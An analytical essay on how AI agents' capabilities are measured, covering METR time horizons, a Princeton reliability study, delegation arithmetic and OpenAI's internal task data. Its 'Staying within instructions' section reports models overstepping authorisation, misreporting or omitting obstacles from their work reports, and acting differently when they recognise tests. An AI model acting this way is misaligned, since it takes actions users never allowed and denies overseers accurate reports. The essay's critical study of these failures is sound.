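METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential growth continued on some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment.

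The best available figures are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The figures have no confidence intervals or stated success rate, so they are much weaker evidence than METR's earlier tables.

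They are at least plausible given the older data. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, a little over nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1, it would have reached about 32 hours by then, not far from a 40-hour week. That doubling time, about 110 days, is somewhat longer than the 89 days METR had measured on TH1.1 for the period since 2024 but almost the same as on TH1.

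### Ahead of the trend, behind the announcements

The fairest test of METR's trend is to extend it from the date of publication and compare it with later results on the same suite. When METR's original paper reported a seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, with a TH1 horizon of 56 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Sonnet. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied the horizon by 2^(9/7), or 2.4, to 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice the projected horizon.

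Agents' horizon grew by a factor of 5.2 in nine months, which implies a doubling time of 3.8 months. (The factor is nearly six if measured from the paper's rounded figure of 50 minutes.) At one doubling every seven months, agents would not have reached Opus 4.5's horizon until July 2026.

The interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 1 hour 50 minutes, so on its own it doesn't rule out the slower trend. But most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested on the same ones. If the suite happened to favour AI agents, it probably raised both models' horizons, which would change the ratio between them much less than either horizon. Other models also beat the trend on TH1. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes in August 2025, compared with about 100 on the trend, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 in November, compared with about 137.

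Opus 4.5 could complete much longer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet half the time, but the length of task it could complete 80% of the time grew more slowly than the trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. At the old pace it would have grown to 37 minutes, but Opus 4.5 reached only 27. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, this was about the same as older models. Part of the shortfall may come from METR's curve, since failures on very easy tasks lower the 80% horizon.

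By spring 2026, models had also moved ahead of the earlier trend at 80% success. Two doublings in the fourteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have produced a 50% horizon of about four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about four hours. The Mythos figures come from the TH1.1 task suite, but switching to that suite had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon by only 7%, too little to explain a fourfold difference.

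Some researchers had expected even more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. The expected cause was a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Companies did increase it, but no very large jump followed. Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

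Agents therefore improved faster than METR's trend but still fell short of what the companies had announced. The trend never implied that agents would be reliable enough to work as digital employees in 2025. Anyone who extended it in March of that year would have expected the best agent at the end of the year to fail half the time on tasks that take a contractor a little over two hours. The actual result was better, but the best agent still failed about half the time on tasks that take a person most of a working day, and it succeeded four times in five only on tasks of up to half an hour.

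### Few long tasks and fewer human timings

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. If the agent in the worked example had succeeded in 18 of 20 runs at every length, the data would not show whether its success rate falls to 50% at, say, 30 hours or 300.

Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. If an agent reliably solves one more of those five, its success rate on them rises by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, well ahead of statistical method. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR doubled the number that take at least eight hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

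Another weakness is that METR often doesn't know how long a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, it had timings for only 5 of 31. Timing a 40-hour task with four attempts would take 160 hours of skilled work, and timing 31 such tasks this way would take almost 5,000. Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the longer tasks added in November are also estimates.

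In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by recalculating the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who fail a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeed. In the earlier example, counting the programmer who gave up would raise the task's estimated length above 64 minutes.

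A systematic error in the timings could move the horizons much further. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The true value of a measured five-hour horizon could then be 2 hours 10 minutes or 11 and a half hours. But an error that makes every task look too short by the same factor changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

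The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks. If METR had, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical programmer needs, and METR would have underestimated the newest models' horizons. Progress would then be faster than METR's chart shows. Poor estimates for the untimed tasks could distort the trend in either direction.

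These checks support METR's claim of rapid exponential growth much better than they support its estimate of any one model's horizon. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that horizons grew several times over between early 2025 and early 2026, but not to determine whether Opus 4.6's horizon was 8, 12 or 20 hours.

### Are equal steps equally hard?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together. A task counts as difficult if even able models tend to fail it. They then estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time, using the same relation for every model.

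The relation between task length and difficulty was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. A small improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, required a much larger improvement.

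To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. Their two new statistical models did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

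This criticism hardly affects the comparison between the trend and Opus 4.5. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of ability almost perfectly once both are on the same scale, so equal steps on METR's chart seem to represent roughly equal gains in ability. But in the flat region, the number of minutes beside a step poorly describes the tasks a model can do.

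The more serious problem concerns longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond the lengths METR had tested, and a month after they wrote, METR extended its suite to much longer tasks. If tasks that take a person a week turn out to be only slightly harder for models than tasks that take a day, perhaps because they mostly involve more typing and waiting, a small improvement could extend an agent's horizon from a day to a week. If week-long tasks are far harder, the horizon could stall even while ability keeps improving at the same pace.

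The shape of METR's curve also can't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI models on mathematical programming problems, compared a METR-style logistic curve with an exponential decline like Ord's. Both curves ranked the models in almost the same order and gave similar horizons. The study concludes that a horizon summarises success on one benchmark, with one group of people as the standard, and is not a fixed property of the model.

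### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. Lee points out that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. If a shop asks an agent to make its online checkout "less confusing", the agent has to find out what confuses customers, and no test can show when the work is finished.

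METR accepts much of this criticism. It reported in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Code may pass every test and still lack documentation or be too tangled for anyone else to maintain. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

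The case for clean tasks is that they are fair and repeatable. People and agents get the same information, and a program scores every model by the same rule, so a rise in the score is unlikely to come from more lenient scoring. If messiness always lowered agents' performance by the same amount, clean tasks would still measure the pace of progress correctly, even though they would overstate how well agents handle messy work.

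The main dispute is whether the penalty is constant. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is growing, citing figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports 46% success in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. That is much lower than the benchmark level, but it is a rapid improvement from 23% in March. The companies and METR choose tasks, estimate human time and define success differently, so the size of the gap between their figures is uncertain.

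METR's November update tried to narrow the gap by including more open-ended tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote Rabanser and colleagues' study of the reliability of 15 models, told MIT Technology Review that the change was welcome but that much more work was needed. A drawback of open-ended tasks is that people have to score many of them and may disagree.

### Why half?

A common objection to METR's chart is that 50% success is far too low a standard, since few people would use an accountant who got half their tax returns wrong. The headline number can also make an agent sound more useful than it is when people shorten "succeeds about half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, mostly in software" to "can do a 12-hour task".

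A 50% success rate is the easiest point to measure because a model's successes and failures are most evenly mixed there, so a few odd results have less influence on the estimate. METR also reports 80% horizons and argues that the two have grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon were always a quarter of the 50% horizon, both would double at the same time, and the choice between them would affect the level of the chart but not its slope. This doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead of the old trend at 50% but behind it at 80%.

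METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter much more. If faulty scoring programs rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon, though its 50% horizon would barely change. METR expects horizons at very high success rates to follow a similar trend but hasn't been able to measure them, so a business that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't tell from the chart how long a task it can safely delegate.

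## How consistent an agent must be to be useful

How often an agent has to be right depends on what happens when it is wrong, so some jobs can use an agent that is right less than 99% of the time. An average success rate doesn't measure the consequences of errors. Suppose two agents each handle 95% of a shop's refunds correctly. The first leaves the other 5% unpaid and lists them for a clerk. The second pays them to the wrong customers and reports that every refund went through. The shop could use the first agent right away, but it would have to check every payment the second one made.

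Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Their own study breaks reliability into parts that a tester can measure separately from accuracy.

### Four parts of reliability

The Princeton group took its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Regulators there set separate limits for the worst failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The group found four recurring concerns in these industries and turned them into twelve measurements, each scored from 0 to 1.

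| Dimension | What a user wants to know | How the group measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Will the agent do the same thing next time? | Repeat each task and compare the results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Will a small change in conditions throw it off? | Divide the success rate after the change by the normal one |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Compare its stated confidence with its results |
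| Safety | How much harm will it do when it breaks a rule? | Count the tasks with a breach and grade the worst breach in each |

The consistency of results on one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way, 0 if exactly half succeed, and 0.36 if four in five do. An agent that always fails a task gets the same score as one that always succeeds, because the group wanted a measure that didn't depend on ability. With only five runs per task, the score is slightly too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success should get 0 but will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all end the same way by luck.

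The group also compares what the agent did in each run. In one run, the Chicago agent might search for flights, search for hotels, buy the flight and book the room. In another, it might buy the flight before searching for hotels. It took the same four actions both times, so its consistency in the mix of actions is 1. Changing one list into the other takes two edits out of four, so its consistency in the order of actions is 0.5. The order matters to the traveller if the flight is non-refundable.

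To test robustness, the researchers reworded each instruction five times, changed details such as data formats and tool names, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability. An agent that normally completes 80% of tasks but only 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75 (60% divided by 80%).

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The group keeps this score out of its overall reliability average because that average would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its database should therefore look at frequency and severity separately.

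### Small gains in two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (the chance that all *k* runs succeed) for τ-bench.

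The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort the success rate, and they can also make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and says it is sure, but the answer key is wrong. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for every model, and predictability and safety improved for almost every model. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad tasks are probably not the main reason it was low.

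Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's online summary of the results describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model, including those from 2026, which means that agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run.

Most models handled tool failures well, usually by retrying or finding another way. Many had more trouble with changes of wording that kept the meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A business can repair a faulty tool but can't control how its customers phrase requests. Bigger models were often no more consistent than small ones. The researchers suggest that bigger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs differ more.

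Newer models may still be much more useful despite these results. An old model might always succeed on 30% of tasks, always fail on 50% and have even odds on the other 20%. A newer one might always succeed on 60%, always fail on 20% and have even odds on the other 20%. Both would have a consistency of 0.8, but a user could depend on the newer one for twice as many tasks. A small model can also look consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. A flat consistency score therefore shows that the unpredictable share of tasks has hardly shrunk, though the share that an agent always gets right may have grown a lot.

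Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with faults and changed formats, so those measures had little room to rise. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are too few to show small differences between models. The evidence is stronger for low consistency than for the exact slope of the reliability trend.

### Knowing which results to check

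After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, then measured the calibration and discrimination of its answers. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To score calibration, the researchers sorted runs into confidence bands, averaged the gaps between mean confidence and success rate across the bands, and subtracted the result from 1. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. They measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so an agent that reports random confidence scores about 0.5.

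Two agents can be equally accurate and equally well calibrated but differ greatly in discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each processes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 800 right. Agent A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Agent B assigns 95% to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% to the other 200, of which 40 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a clerk with time to check 200 claims would find about 40 of Agent A's 200 errors by checking at random, and 160 of Agent B's by checking the answers with 20% confidence.

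Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On open-ended work, then, an agent that is right about 80% of the time may report about 80% confidence on average, but its confidence in each answer may not show which ones are wrong. A manager can use the average to decide whether to use the agent, but the clerk still won't know which claims to check.

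Poor calibration is much the easier of the two faults to fix. If an agent reports 99% confidence on claims it gets right and 97% on claims it gets wrong, it is far too confident about its errors. But the insurer can learn from past results to check every claim below 98%. If the agent reports the same confidence for both, the insurer can't separate them by adjusting the numbers.

The Princeton group's overall score for predictability combines both properties. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent A gets 0.84 and Agent B gets 0.93. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence would get 0.95 with no discrimination. The score can therefore rise just because an agent has become more accurate, even if its user still can't tell where the errors are.

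### When delegation pays

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long the task would take a person (*h*), the chance that the agent succeeds (*p*) and how long it takes to review the result (*r*). Assume for now that the reviewer notices every failure and that a person then does the task from scratch. Without the agent, the task costs *h*. With it, the cost is *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so the expected saving is

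*ph* − *r*.

If an agent's success rate *p* is 46%, as OpenAI's was on its own research tasks, delegating a four-hour task that takes half an hour to review saves an average of 0.46 × 4 − 0.5, or 1.34 hours, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Delegation breaks even when *p* equals *r*/*h*, the review time divided by the task time, which is 12.5% here.

Errors that slip past the reviewer can easily outweigh the time saved. If each task has a 10% chance of such an error, and repairing it takes 20 hours on top of the time to do the task properly, the expected loss is 2 hours per task. Delegation then loses a net 0.66 hours per task. This can happen even when the reviewer isn't careless. The agent fails 54% of the time, so a 10% chance of an undetected error means the reviewer catches more than four in five failures. Delegation would break even if the chance fell to 6.7%.

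The same arithmetic explains why an agent with a 50% success rate can be valuable for coding but useless for payments. The figures in the next table are invented but plausible.

| | Fixing a fault in a program | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Agent's success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Time to review | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Chance of an undetected error | 5% | 5% |
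| Extra cost of such an error | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected saving per task | 1 hour 24 minutes | −30.5 minutes |

A programmer can test and read an agent's short code change, and undo it later if it causes trouble. Checking an invoice takes almost as long as paying it, so using an agent to pay invoices would add half a minute to each one, even if the person checking caught every error. Money sent to the wrong account may also take days to recover.

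Better agents help with payments, but they have to be much better. At a success rate of 98%, with a reviewer who catches nine failures in ten, the agent saves 42 seconds per invoice. If the company skips the review, every failure goes unnoticed, and delegation pays only if

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *h*),

where *C* is the extra cost of an undetected error. For the invoice that means a success rate above 99.2%. For the four-hour task with a 20-hour error, it means 83%.

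An agent that succeeds 90% of the time still saves time without human review if an undetected failure costs less than nine times as much as the task itself. An agent that sorts a company's incoming email into folders could easily meet that condition, though one that issues refunds probably couldn't. Princeton's summary therefore goes too far as a general rule when it calls 90% success with unpredictable failures "unacceptable" for automation, where no person reviews the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue more convincingly that coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors because a person usually looks at the code before it takes effect.

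Better discrimination also saves time. Suppose that each of the 1,000 insurance claims takes a clerk an hour, a review takes 18 minutes and catches every error, and each undetected error adds two hours of work. With Agent A, the insurer's best option is to review every result, which saves 500 hours. With Agent B, it can accept the 800 confident results without review and give the other 200 claims to clerks. This saves 680 hours, 36% more than with Agent A, although Agent B is no more accurate.

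The formula leaves out the price of running the agent and the time spent writing good instructions, both of which make delegation less attractive. It also treats a failed attempt as worthless, though an agent that finds a bug but fails to fix it may have done the hardest part. Longer tasks are more attractive to delegate only if review stays quick. At 50% success, delegating a 40-hour task saves 15 hours on average if review takes 5 hours, but nothing if review takes 20.

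### Staying within instructions

An agent can finish a task successfully and still do something the user never allowed. A manager might ask it to compare suppliers and find that it has signed a contract with the best one. The harm from overstepping adds to the harm from failure, and a higher success rate doesn't reduce it.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

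According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that models can become "lazy" when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. This trade-off is hard to avoid on long tasks, because an agent that stops at the first obstacle will rarely finish, while one that always looks for a way around may do something its user has ruled out.

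Test results for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, depend heavily on who does the testing. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their assigned target when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to take serious unauthorised actions.

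The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so both may be right. A model that never oversteps in one kind of test can still do so in another. Even within one kind of test, a clean record doesn't rule out overstepping, because an agent that oversteps in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without doing so.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, particularly those involving agent work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Based on the quoted results, OpenAI seems to have restored the model's general conduct to about GPT-6 Astra's level, but the honesty of its reports, Jain's other concern, was still worse.

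The report also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more dependable in its results than it is in ordinary use. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. One release tested by its own maker is weak evidence of a trend, but it fits the Princeton finding that reliability doesn't automatically improve with ability.

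When an agent doesn't report a problem, the omission can hurt the user more than the problem itself. Suppose an agent adding up a company's spending for the year can't open the November file, so it uses an estimate. If it reports this, the accountant can find the file and correct the total in a few minutes. Otherwise, she has to check all twelve months or risk publishing a wrong figure. In the four-hour example, even if she catches every error, lengthening the review from half an hour to two hours turns the saving of 1.34 hours into a loss of 10 minutes.

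## How agents do on real work

When a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run slowed down overnight, the request comes without a scoring program and may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. AI companies have large records of such requests, which are among the best evidence of whether benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents.

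### Delegated research at OpenAI

For the September figures, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of past work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and looked at how often the agent doing the work had succeeded in each group. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

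The classifier couldn't always tell how a task had turned out, and OpenAI left those cases out. If it could classify 700 of 1,000 tasks and found 322 successes, the reported success rate would be 46%. The true rate would be 32% if the other 300 tasks were all failures and 62% if they were all successes. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low, because a researcher who stops replying to an agent may have got what she needed or may have given up.

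OpenAI's November figures cover only work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The September figures also counted successes with human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. An intervention might be supplying a missing file name or telling the agent that its whole approach was wrong, so the count doesn't show how much of the work a person did.

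The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Two of the rates in this table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), by the Russian technology site iXBT, and the other three come from OpenAI's own summary.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
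| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The pattern is similar in broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An agent monitoring a run has to notice that something looks wrong and tell someone, while one writing serving code has to change a large system without breaking it, and a small fault may appear only when thousands of people use the model at once. The tasks near the bottom of the table may also be longer, which would explain part of the difference.

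Because success rates differ between kinds of work, the rise from March to October may partly reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring and serving code, and agents succeed at the rates in the table. They would succeed 38.5% of the time if a quarter of the tasks were monitoring, and 52% if half were, without improving at either job. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may affect its figures, and there is some evidence that they did. OpenAI reported in September that agents' output had increased notably since January on technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work they do best.

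But OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level work. Someone who trusted an agent with a routine three-hour job in March may give it an awkward three-hour job in October, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI would have to rerun its March tasks with the October models to separate the two effects from real progress. Since success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, changes in the mix of tasks probably don't account for all of the improvement.

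### An intern by September

OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it now says it met this goal. Unlike most predictions for 2025, this one had a date and, eventually, a definition. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

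A month after that announcement, agents working alone failed at about two thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Both claims can be true, because "can carry out" describes what an agent is capable of and "under human direction" allows for help along the way. An intern who finished a third of her one-day assignments without help would still be useful to a supervisor with time to spare, but much less useful to one who had hoped to stop supervising.

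OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. If 16 agents each attempt a three-hour task and succeed 46% of the time, about nine of them will fail. The researcher has to find out which ones, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

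OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade-offs were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Researchers' behavior is better evidence. Several teams held office hours for researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic.

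The researchers still decided what to study. Those working on safety and the later stages of training told OpenAI that all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from people, though models helped to carry them out. Some who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed ideas together with Codex. Staff still considered themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging code, data and scientific writing, but iXBT reported that one of them was not at all sure this would last.

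### Sixteen minutes

The writer Ramez Naam gives the most pessimistic reading of OpenAI's data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks up to about 16 minutes long. Using a similar chart that Google published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, he estimates about nine minutes for Google's agents. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

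Naam compares these numbers with what benchmarks would suggest. He starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and extends it to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on this index. This projects horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the companies' figures above. By his calculation, *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of a very fast takeoff, overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete more than a hundredfold.

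If agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks had a constant hazard rate (the same chance of failing in every minute of work), they would complete 80% of 52-minute tasks, taking three hours as the length of the longer ones. That is much longer than sixteen minutes. But at a constant rate they would also complete only 21% of six-hour tasks (46% squared), and OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours is 35%. Success therefore declines more slowly with length than it would at a constant rate, which is consistent with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

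When the curve is this flat, agents succeed four times in five only on much shorter tasks. The last two rows of the table show the horizons implied by a curve like METR's. The curve is drawn through OpenAI's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of three hours and six hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
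| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The last figure is very close to Naam's, though the match is partly luck. He used more of OpenAI's data and raised his result to allow for requests that no agent could have fulfilled. The 17-minute estimate also relies on extending a curve to tasks much shorter than any used to fit it. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives 10 minutes. Still, Naam's figure is plausible, and the 52-minute estimate, which assumes a constant hazard rate, is probably too high.

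Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. The 80% figures in the table are consistent with his argument, since the implied horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. But the implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling every five months. That is faster than the seven-month doubling METR reported in 2025 but slower than the latest estimate of 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same split between its 50% and 80% horizons on METR's own tasks.

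Naam's conclusion about slow progress therefore depends heavily on his choice of 80%. The choice is reasonable because users who want to stop checking need at least that success rate. But an 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with the agent. For example, no agent can plot data that someone has deleted. If one request in ten were impossible in this way, the October 80% horizon on the remaining requests would be 28 minutes instead of 17. Naam made a similar adjustment and says it hardly changes his overall conclusions.

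### Whose hours?

METR timed skilled people who were new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know well. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the expert is ten times faster, an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's scale is 24 minutes on the expert's scale, not much more than the 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam replies that a factor of ten can't close his gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold, but he measures those gaps from a projection. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon of four hours is 15 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI. At 50% success, METR's figure for the same model is at least 16 hours, about seven times the 2 hours 21 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. This comparison understates the gap a little, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. If the 40-hour week reported in the press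 for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, the gap is about 17-fold.

Unfamiliarity with the project could therefore explain much or little of the difference, depending on whose time OpenAI was estimating. If its estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, they have to be multiplied by some factor to be comparable with METR's. If they are for a capable person new to the project, they need no correction, and real work is far harder for agents than the benchmark suggests. In its September report, OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take.

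An OpenAI researcher who wants an agent to be right 80% of the time can give it about 15 minutes of work. She can give it much more if she has time to check the result, or if agents rarely fail at that kind of task.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that agents had a large effect on the pace of AI research at the company. Their unsupervised work alone would have had little effect. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key members of staff.

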